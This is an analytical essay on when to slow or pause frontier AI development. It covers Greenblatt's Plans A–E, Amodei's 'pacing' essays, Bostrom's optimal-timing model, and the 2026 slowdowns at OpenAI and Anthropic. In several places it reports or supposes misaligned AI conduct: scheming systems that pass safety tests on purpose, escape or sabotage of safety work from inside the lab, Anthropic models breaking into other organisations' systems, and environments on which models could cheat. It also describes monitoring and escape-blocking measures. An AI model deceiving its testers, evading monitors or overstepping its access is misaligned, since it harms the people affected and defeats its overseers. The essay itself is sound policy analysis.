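Greenblatt and Larsen say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome of their own plan, which includes a pause of a few months. With so little time, the company would sometimes have to go ahead despite substantial risk because its rivals would pose a greater one, and it might never know how large the risk was.

They also don't expect anyone to follow the plan closely. They guess that companies will scale up too quickly, past the levels where they should stop, and then hand off too late because people want to stay involved. There may be no deliberate handoff. People would gradually become too slow to keep track of what was happening, and AI systems would end up in charge by default.

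The plan is still reasonable for a company in that position, since a takeover could be the most likely result of even the best available choice. But the plan being reasonable is poor evidence that the position is acceptable.

### Why the slowdown is short

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already set out how plans should change with how much support safety has. The roadmap's months-long pause belongs to Plan C.

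| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which helps its companies to gain time | One to three years |
| C | The leading company | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power | No slowdown to rely on |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

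Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal estimates, and the gap of 68 percentage points doesn't measure what ten extra years are worth, because a world that could agree on Plan A would also take the danger more seriously and spend far more on reducing it. Still, he clearly does not think a few months are ideal, since he gave Plan A the lowest risk of all even though he recommended that people concentrate on Plans C and D.

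*AI 2040: Plan A* describes what the same circle of researchers would do with more time. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explained that the scenario gives America unusual foresight and has it make only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to thwart it. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox summarised its central event as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better AI systems. The deal prevents superintelligence from arriving in 2030, and the world spends a cautious decade on alignment and on spreading the power of the technology more widely.

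This plan still reserves most of the research time for when models are very capable. Development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. One author described the story as largely one of having a huge amount of time with AI at roughly human level. The difference is that the two countries slow down together, so neither has to restart because the other is catching up.

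The scenario's authors would consider a delay lasting beyond 2040. The scenario includes a more restrictive option, Plan S, and people discussing it have mentioned a version that would aim for a delay of more than 25 years. When a commenter argued for a blanket ban on new models, one of the authors replied that Plan S was a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

Alexander gave one argument for keeping pauses short even if nobody is catching up. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that a world without AI had a better than even chance of ruin or severe decline within a century, with engineered diseases the most likely cause. This is a strong argument against never building advanced AI, but a much weaker one against a ten-year delay. If a 50% risk were spread evenly over the century, the risk in any ten years would be about 7%. Alexander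 expected the trouble to come after a few generations, so the risk in the early years would be lower. By his numbers, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by about a third.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

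MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quoted the signatories' request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to pause. As Nolan put it, they wanted to be able to slow AI down if it ever became necessary. Their request fits a conditional pause well and answers the objection that governments need years to prepare for one, but it would also suit someone who hoped to slow AI much sooner. The letter doesn't match any one of Greenblatt's plans, because the signatories didn't say how long a slowdown should last or what should trigger it. If governments built the tools, though, a pause like the one in Plan A would become more feasible, and companies would be less likely to be left with only the months in Plan C.

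In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though progress would still seem fast. He hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, which he thought could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to advance alignment (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

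This is close to Plan B in length, but Amodei wanted companies to begin slowing before they reached the critical level, and to keep training models while they slowed down. He agreed with people who favor waiting that safety research is worth more on capable models, but judged that models had become capable enough by 2026. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, recounted his view that the 2023 letter calling for a pause had been premature, because studying alignment risks in the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. In his view, the models of 2026 were "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

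Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months, powerful misaligned agents might be able to create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. If damage on that scale counts as a catastrophe, a slowdown that began in September 2026 would already have been in crunch time. In 2023 Stein-Perlman wrote that it would be bad for the leading companies to slow down together right away, but great for them to do so in crunch time. Someone who shares his reasoning and Amodei's forecast would now have to favour slowing down immediately.

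The lead over China still limited how far Amodei was prepared to slow down. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with independent evaluators inside each company to check that it complied. Companies that slow down together don't lose ground to one another, but they would still lose ground to Chinese developers. According to The Indian Express, he made it a condition that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore also supported restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting models better against theft.

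On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second part, in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued that the right choices could make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), took this to mean that companies could reduce the risk to an acceptable level through excellent day-to-day practice and moderate caution. If they can, an extra year or two may be enough.

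The AI Futures Project disagreed the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China was much shorter than that. Lifland and his colleagues did not believe that anyone was a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems speeding up the research. They wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. They would fall back on going as slowly as America's lead allowed only if those negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless.

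## Bostrom's model of how long to wait

In most plans for a late slowdown, how long it can last depends on a rival's progress. Even a world without rivals would have to decide when to stop waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tried to calculate the best moment. Under a wide range of assumptions, his answer, which he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", was to move quickly towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and then pause briefly before deploying it in full.

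Bostrom is known for arguing that even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction is worth an enormous amount, because so many people could live in the future. In this paper he counts only the people alive now. He thinks that, for them, building superintelligence is like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might find cures for ageing and disease.

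Bostrom's simplest comparison is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* therefore gives an expected 1,400(1 − *x*) years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below about 33%. Even when launching today is better than never launching, it may be much worse than launching the same system three years later.

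### When to stop waiting

To find the best launch date, Bostrom gives each person a yearly risk of death of *m*₀ = 1/40 before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Launching also carries a risk *P* of killing everyone, which safety work reduces at a steady proportional rate *k*. If the risk today is *p*₀, after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*kt*).

Suppose the risk is 20% and *k* is 0.5. If the world waits, 2.5% of people die each year before launch, and each of them loses an 80% chance of 1,400 more years. That is a loss of 28 years per person for each year of waiting. Meanwhile the risk is falling at a rate of ten percentage points a year, which is worth 140 years per person, and everyone who survives also gets the year itself. Waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, there is less of it left to remove, and eventually the gain shrinks to the size of the loss. That happens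 when

*m*₀(1 − *P*) = *kP* + *m*₁,

and solving for *P* gives the level of risk at which to launch:

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

An appendix to the paper states the same rule as a waiting time, *t* = (1/*k*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], which is how long the risk takes to fall from *p*₀ to that level. If the risk is already lower, the best choice is to launch immediately. From a starting risk of 20%, the rule gives these waits:

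| *k* (per year) | Fall in risk over one year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 32% | None |
| 0.28 | 24% | 8% | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 9 months |

The best wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, fast enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to take years. When the work is slow, a year of it removes too little risk to make up for the deaths during that year. When it is very fast, the world should wait for a much lower risk but gets there within months. With higher starting risks, even slow progress can justify very long waits. For example, if the risk is 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 35 years.

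People following the rule would eventually launch, because with each year they waited, the risk would fall and the remaining wait would be a year shorter. A reader of the paper had worried that they would never launch because they would find every year that they should wait another three. Bostrom describes a more plausible way for a delay to become endless, in which the people in charge are never old or sick and each new group may have its own reasons to put off the launch.

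The result hardly depends on the 1,400-year lifespan, which looks like the weakest part of the model. If people would live for a million years after a successful launch, the wait at *k* = 0.5 would still be about 2.9 years, because *m*₁ is already tiny compared with *m*₀. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the wait would be about five years. The wait also depends on the age of the people deciding. By the same rule, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait only four or five months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly four years.

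Bostrom then adds a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after launch, and aversion to risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that these additions affect the best wait far more when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best wait is between 1.9 and 2.6 years in all his main variants. If it starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best plan ranges from launching immediately to waiting 612 years. The model therefore gives little guidance to people who expect slow progress on safety until they settle these questions of value.

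### A burst of progress after AGI

So far, a year of safety work removes the same share of the risk whenever it happens, so the late weight is one. Bostrom's more elaborate version divides time at the arrival of AGI. Before then, in what he calls Phase 1, researchers can study only the forerunners of the system that matters. Once they have the system itself to study and to help them, he expects a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as they run out of easy problems. He divides the period after AGI into four subphases:

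| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a | 0.3 years (3.6 months) | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | Unlimited | 2% |

The late weight follows from these rates. If risk falls by 5% a year before AGI, a month of subphase 2a reduces risk proportionally about 23 times as much as a month of Phase 1. Over 2a and 2b together, the late weight averages almost ten, close to Christiano's estimate. If risk falls by 10% a year before AGI, the average is nearer to five.

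Bostrom first treats the arrival date of AGI as fixed and asks how long the pause after it should be. He then considers shortening Phase 1 as well, in the extreme case by building AGI immediately. The table below gives some of his results. The starting risk is the risk from launching today, before any of the safety work in Phase 1.

| Time to AGI and yearly fall in risk until then | Starting risk | Best pause if AGI's date is fixed | Best launch date if Phase 1 can be shortened, relative to AGI's original date |
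|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 5% | 20% | 9.4 months | 3.7 years before |
| 5 years, 5% | 50% | 1.3 years | 3.7 years before |
| 5 years, 5% | 80% | 2.2 years | 2.2 years after |
| 10 years, 5% | 20% | 3.6 months | 8.7 years before |
| 10 years, 5% | 80% | 1.3 years | 2.8 years before |
| 20 years, 10% | 20% | None | 18.7 years before |
| 20 years, 10% | 80% | 3.6 months | 12 years before |

In the second row, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. At Bostrom's assumed rates, the launch would then carry a 26% risk. If the world instead spent five years on Phase 1 before the same pause, the risk would fall to 20%, but roughly another 12% of the people alive today would die during those five years. A typical person's chance of living to see a successful launch is about 72% on the fast plan and 68% on the slow one. When the starting risk is 80%, the five years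 reduce the risk enough to outweigh the extra deaths.

This differs from the usual argument for speeding up, which is that moving faster now makes crunch time longer. In Bostrom's model, the pause after AGI can be any length, however quickly AGI arrived, so hurrying through Phase 1 only reduces the time for safety research. The reason to hurry is that fewer people die before the launch, and safety research goes much faster during the pause, which makes up for some of the loss. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the arrival date of AGI very much. He thinks company leaders or governments may have more control over the pause afterwards.

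### Letting tests decide

Bostrom calculates a fixed pause by assuming that people know how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, he assumes that they don't. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the remaining risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing its test. After each result, the decision-makers update their estimate of the risk, then either launch the system or keep working on it.

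These tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems but poor at telling fairly safe ones apart. A system with a 10% risk is 18 times as likely to pass as one with a 95% risk (90% against 5%), but only slightly more likely to pass than one with a 20% risk (90% against 80%).

Testing replaces a fixed launch date with a policy for deciding when to launch, which can make the average wait longer or shorter. When AGI is five years off and risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause without tests is 1.3 years and leaves an average risk of 20.2%. With tests, the average pause grows to 3.2 years and the risk falls to 17.3%. If AGI already exists and progress is faster later in the pause, testing instead shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points. Testing never increases expected value by more than about 4%, which Bostrom attributes partly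 to how infrequent and insensitive he made the tests. He also leaves out how test results can help later research.

The bigger problem is that a dangerous system may pass safety tests on purpose. In Bostrom's model, more dangerous systems fail tests more often. But a scheming system might behave well whenever it recognised a test, in which case a pass would be weak evidence of safety. Bostrom acknowledges that the policy also requires people in charge who will delay a launch after a bad result.

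### What the late pause depends on

Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst of safety progress after AGI, but no measurements. The 70% and 25% rates and their durations, 3.6 months and one year, are his assumptions. When he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

The lengths Bostrom assumes for his subphases largely determine the pauses he recommends. He reports 56 combinations of scenario and starting risk with AGI's date fixed, and 44 of them call for a pause. In 32 of those, the best pause is 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, exactly when a subphase ends, because his stopping rule accepts more risk when progress slows. Without the adjustments for discounting, quality of life and risk aversion, the rule is to launch once the risk is below 2% during subphase 2a, or below 8% during 2b. If progress then slows to 5% a year, a risk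 of up to 32% becomes acceptable, so a world whose risk is between 8% and 32% after 1.3 years should launch at that point.

Without the burst of safety progress, there may be no reason to pause. If safety work kept reducing the risk by 5% a year after AGI arrived, a world facing a 20% risk should launch immediately. The model therefore shows what follows from giving late safety work a high weight, but it isn't evidence for that weight.

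The pause also comes later than Scott Alexander's surgical pause, which would stop just short of dangerous AI. Bostrom's pause begins once AGI exists and ends when people deploy it widely. In the model, AI can kill everyone only when people launch it, so researchers can hold a finished system for years and study it without adding to the danger. In practice, they would be running it, gradually increasing its capabilities and relying on it for research. A system that could cause a catastrophe after deployment might also cause one from inside the laboratory, by escaping or by sabotaging the safety work. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason not to assume that containment would work.

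Suppose that holding the system carries a 10% yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Adding this to the ordinary death rate raises *m*₀ from 0.025 to 0.125. Under the stopping rule, the world should then launch during subphase 2b at any risk below about 30%, instead of waiting for the risk to fall to 8%. The pause would be short because pausing is itself dangerous, and the launch would still be very risky.

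Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is near, for example through new biological weapons or war. In his case with a 95% starting risk, AGI five years away and 5% yearly progress until then, doubling the death rate after AGI arrives shortens the best pause from 5 years to 1.3. But he doesn't include a risk from creating the system. A later pause couldn't remove that risk, and hurrying through Phase 1 would leave less time to reduce it.

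The model also leaves out rivals. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leader to use up its own lead on a pause. But he puts the current lead at "a small number of months", and many of the best pauses in his model last 1.3 years or more. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres were idle.

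### Whose interests count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI, but says Bostrom's paper shocked him. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and considers little besides the length and quality of people's own lives. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should take such a momentous step without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

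Häggström pointed out that some of Bostrom's cases favour launching immediately at a 95% risk, but this happens only when safety work makes no progress, so waiting can't help. Häggström's complaint about consent is harder to answer, because calculating what would benefit people doesn't give anyone the right to risk their lives.

He also accused Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, making a bold claim with a modest one to retreat to when challenged. Bostrom could always say that he had only worked out what follows from one point of view. The accusation has some merit, since the paper states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit likewise predicted that people would quote the paper as a vague argument for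 acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

Kulveit mainly objected that people alive today care about more than their own years of life, including their children's happiness and the world's survival. Bostrom replied that he would not argue his standard was correct, only that it could be part of a more plausible moral view and was worth studying separately. He added that people also care about their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch, and that the wish for the world to survive belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. But a person's wish for humanity to survive is one of her present interests, so a study of existing people's interests can't simply leave it out.

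The forum user habryka was harsher. He compared Bostrom's standard to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others to avoid it. By the same reasoning, he said, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, but as Bostrom then pointed out, philosophers routinely work out what follows from one theoretical position.

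Another commenter proposed a deal that would kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the remaining 3% a lifespan of 1,400 years. This gives the same life expectancy as launching superintelligence with a 97% risk of killing everyone. If anything, the deal is better, because the survivors could have descendants, yet almost everyone would find it horrifying. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between going out to kill people and allowing technology to progress.

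One reader tested how much the results depend on the narrow standard. With a 20% starting risk and progress of 10% a year, the best wait in the basic model is eight months. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. They could still expect to live for about a thousand years. With this change, every wait in Bostrom's basic table is at least four years.

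A person who cared only about humanity's survival would wait even longer. Her stopping rule would ignore individual deaths and replace *m*₀ with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk were 0.1%, an invented figure, the wait from a 20% starting risk would be about nine years at *k* = 0.5, compared with 2.9 in Bostrom's version. At *k* = 0.05, where Bostrom's rule gives no wait at all, it would be about 46 years. She would also have much less reason to hurry through Phase 1, since the main benefit of hurrying is that fewer people die before the launch. She would still have reason to pause after AGI, provided the burst of progress actually happened and the system could be held safely.

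People who care only about their own lives may have ways to live longer other than superintelligence. Several commenters suggested that better medicine, or freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, could make it safer to wait. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer delay, but he thought few people would choose to be frozen and noted that research on ageing had been slow. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, and gave this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

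## The case for slowing down now

In Bostrom's model, a pause can begin on the day AGI arrives and last as long as people want. Katja Grace doubts that anyone will have that much control. In her 2026 post, she answers each of the usual reasons for waiting with a claim she considers at least as likely to be true. Most of her answers concern whether a society that waits will manage to stop at all, so she could accept that late research is far more productive.

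### Grace's four answers

Grace objects to waiting until the last moment to pause AI, because stopping takes time and AI grows more dangerous in the meantime. One of her readers listed the steps to an international pause: winning over policymakers and the public, working out details such as how to track AI chips, negotiating, negotiating again when the first round fails, and then waiting for a start date that might be two years off. This reader thought the world was several years into the first two steps and still had a long way to go.

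Another reader thought a frightened US government could act much faster. It could get about 80% of the way by telling the big American companies to stop and settling the details later, and the reader took its recent controls on Anthropic's Fable model as a sign that it could move quickly. Someone objected that halting public release while development continues is in many ways worse than useless. The reader who expected a fast American stop also accepted that China would take longer to bring in, because it would have to trust the warnings and agree to monitoring. An emergency stop in one country may therefore be quick, but it uses up that country's lead, and the agreement that would protect the lead takes longer to reach.

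Grace also argues that a first pause would make a second much easier, in response to people who tell her that society can manage only so much pausing. Many people, she says, withhold their support because they think a pause is impossible, and one success would show them that it is possible. It would also leave in place the means to carry out another. She adds that nobody should want to try the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters.

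Grace expects an early pause to increase public support for AI safety, though others fear it would turn the public against it. She believes that much of the public hates AI but feels powerless because they have accepted that nobody can stop technological progress. She thinks more of them would act if they saw their institutions change its course. A reader doubted that the public hates AI, since AI apps have topped the download charts for years. But people can use a product and still want the government to restrain the companies that make it.

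Finally, people tell Grace that today's models aren't dangerous. She thinks some of them already are, somewhat, and that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are. By the time everyone is confident, it will be very late to start. Events in 2026 support her. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The earliest break-in happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, which cites Anthropic's own account. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The break-ins were not catastrophes, but a developer that misses a fault this serious could miss a worse one.

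One reader complained that Grace never explained what "pause now" would mean in practice, and so didn't really answer thoughtful people who favour waiting. Another thought she was asking whether people who would support some kind of pause later have a good reason not to support the same pause today. A company acting alone may have a good reason to wait, because it can use up its lead over competitors only once.

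### When slowing now costs a later slowdown

Stein-Perlman argued that slowing AI now mostly does not prevent slowing it later, but he made an exception for leads. A numerical example shows why he distinguished a cap on training runs from a rise in the price of computing power.

Suppose company A is eight months ahead of company B, and each can afford a training run twice as large every six months. For one year, the government bans runs larger than A's latest. B matches that run after eight months, so A has no lead when the ban ends. Suppose instead that a tax doubles the price of computing power. Each company then reaches every later size of run six months later than it would have, and A is still eight months ahead.

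The example counts only the size of training runs. During the ban, A could improve its algorithms and keep part of its lead. The tax could also shrink the lead if B bought its computing power abroad, or if a friendly government paid the difference.

Whether the ban was a mistake depends on what A would have done with its lead. The ban gives safety researchers 12 extra months at today's productivity. With a late weight of five, an eight-month pause by A in crunch time would have been worth 40 of those months. If the chance of A pausing was below 30%, the ban yields more research on average. Greenblatt and Larsen, whose roadmap relies on the leader pausing, expect companies to scale up past the point where they should stop, so a chance that low is plausible. The tax gives researchers only six extra months, but it leaves A free to pause later.

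An international pause can also use up the leader's lead over developers who don't comply. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, considered a rogue developer that continues with a tenth of the leader's computing power while the leader pauses. He cited an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the rogue developer would catch up in a little over two years, or in about four and a half years if it had a hundredth of the leader's computing power.

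A one-year pause now would therefore use nearly half the time available against the stronger rogue, unless the leader widened the gap again before a second pause. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause if fewer people work on them with less computing power for experiments, although AI systems that do research could speed up that improvement. He guesses that a large coalition could hold back dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling computing power. That is much longer than one company's lead provides, but still limited.

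### Overhang after an early pause

In the example of the ban, the two companies end up level only if they stop preparing for larger runs. If their budgets keep growing and they keep buying chips, A can train a model with four times as much computing power as soon as the ban ends, while B can manage only about 1.6 times. A regains its lead, but capability jumps suddenly. Critics of an early pause sometimes predict both a lost lead and a large overhang, but in this example, the more of its lead A keeps, the larger the overhang.

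Stein-Perlman worried that after a temporary slowdown, AI progress might partly catch up with its old trend. Dangerous AI would still arrive later, but crunch time would be shorter. With a late weight of five, a one-year pause now would do research more harm than good if it shortened crunch time by more than about two and a half months. This is more likely the closer crunch time is. If companies use up their stored chips within a year and crunch time is three years away, the catch-up will be over before crunch time starts, but if crunch time is only months away, the catch-up could take up most of it.

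Limits on computing power may also push researchers towards more efficient algorithms. One opponent of pausing argued that this would make progress harder to control, because small groups could use the new methods without the huge data centres that make today's leading developers easy to find. Carlsmith answers that governments could tighten the limits over time to offset better algorithms. He still counts overhang among the possible harms of a pause, because society could suddenly face several years of built-up progress it had not adapted to.

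### Practice and backlash

Grace's claim that a first pause makes the next one easier led her readers to argue about Covid. One reader wasn't sure the world was as prepared for a pandemic as it had been in 2020. This reader assumed that most people had agreed in principle before then that emergency measures might be necessary. The reader said there was less agreement once governments imposed the measures, more people seemed to judge them harshly afterwards, and opponents had since had years to organise.

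Another reader replied that lockdowns had disrupted everyone's lives, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. This reader added that people still remembered how to adapt to restrictions and would probably take the early stages of a new pandemic more seriously. Someone else suggested Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that rapidly produced Covid vaccines, as a model for the next pandemic. This second person also thought the public would respond faster to a visibly deadlier disease, and that a second AI pause would likewise come when AI was more dangerous.

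The sceptic granted that scientists had learned a lot from Covid, but thought public attitudes had got worse. The sceptic argued that doing something once helps later only if people agree, both then and afterwards, that it was fair, effective and worthwhile. This seems the most useful point in the exchange, because it separates officials' skill from the public's willingness. Officials who had run one AI pause would know more about inspecting data centres even if the pause had been unpopular, but voters might still refuse a second one, particularly if they couldn't see the harm the first had prevented.

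The idea that most people would hardly notice a pause may also be out of date. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A long pause would now cost Anthropic's shareholders money, giving them reason to oppose the next one.

During the 2023 debate on pausing, one participant said he couldn't think of many treaties or treaty negotiations that had backfired, although most had failed to achieve exactly what people hoped. He thought there was a better case that a treaty can hinder a stronger one. The same could happen with AI if a weak early pause convinced politicians that they had dealt with the problem.

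Backlash would have to be both likely and severe to outweigh the research gained from an early pause. With a late weight of five, an early pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of a late pause by 20 points. If the early pause has an even chance of causing a backlash that lowers the later chance by 30 points, and otherwise makes no difference, the average loss is 15 points, so pausing now is still better. If the backlash would lower it by 50 points, the average loss is 25 and the society should wait. With a late weight of ten, it should wait in both cases.

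Waiting could also make it harder to win support for a pause. One of Grace's readers expected campaigning for one to become much more difficult once AI could flood the internet with persuasive articles against it.

### Carlsmith on when to slow down

Carlsmith puts most weight on "building the brakes", which means giving companies and governments the ability to slow AI down if stronger evidence shows that they need to. He doesn't choose between slowing now and slowing later. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold AI back a good deal, especially as AI came close to being powerful enough to transform the world. He also thinks political support could change dramatically once AI affects people's lives more directly, and that AI might help countries check on one another. Both would make a later slowdown easier than one today.

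One argument Carlsmith gives for pausing earlier is that a later pause could hold AI at a more dangerous level. As AI improves, more people may become able to make biological weapons, and defences may not keep up. Carlsmith uses a yearly risk of about 0.1% for existential catastrophes that don't involve AI. If better AI raised this to 0.5%, an invented figure, a five-year pause at that level would carry a risk of about 2.5%, compared with 0.5% for the same pause today.

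Countries that intend to race until the last moment may also lose the chance to stop together. Carlsmith considers two rivals who each face a 50% risk of extinction if they build superintelligence first, a 60% risk if the other does, and a 10% risk if neither rushes. Each has good reason to race if it expects the other to, but may be better off holding back if it expects the other to hold back. A government that announces it will slow down only at the end gives its rival a reason to keep racing until then, although a rival that doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless.

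Carlsmith also warns against imagining a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress before the race resumes unchanged. He prefers rules that require developers to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability. Regulators could adjust the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. With these rules, nobody would have to pick a single date for the pause. But developers might have to stop several times, so they would need the practice that Grace wants them to get. A company that was the only one following the rules would also lose part of its lead at each stop.

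### How quickly OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In 2026 the two companies halted parts of their work several times, which gives some evidence of how long stopping takes. The table lists the main cases.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
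| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks from November |

OpenAI has already slowed down on a smaller scale. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed, then used what it learned to build new tests.

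OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a summer slowdown prompted by the attack on Hugging Face and by early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. As soon as the attack came to light, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

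OpenAI spent much of the time on containment and monitoring. It isolated risky work from the internet and from other internal systems, and began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol had access to tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company also applied its main alignment methods at more stages of training. It admitted that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

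Some of the delayed work was probably safety research. In August, many Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment projects first. This is a problem for the argument for pausing late, which relies on researchers using the strongest models during the pause. If those models are too dangerous to run until the company has rebuilt its security, the company will have to spend part of the pause rebuilding it.

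Smaller training runs continued throughout August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August under stricter requirements, and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, and the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by one of the models in a separate test. In response, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a detector that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation, and wrote rules for outside testers. By the end of August it had resumed both kinds of tests and most of its reinforcement learning, but some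 high-risk training environments still needed staff review or a better detector.

Anthropic had also slowed part of its work in April, before any of these incidents became public. It was producing training environments faster than it could check them, so for about a month it froze all changes to the ones in use. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of these environments for faults, including tasks that a model could cheat on, and reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them. People hope a pause will make time for this kind of work, and Anthropic did it without waiting for its most dangerous model.

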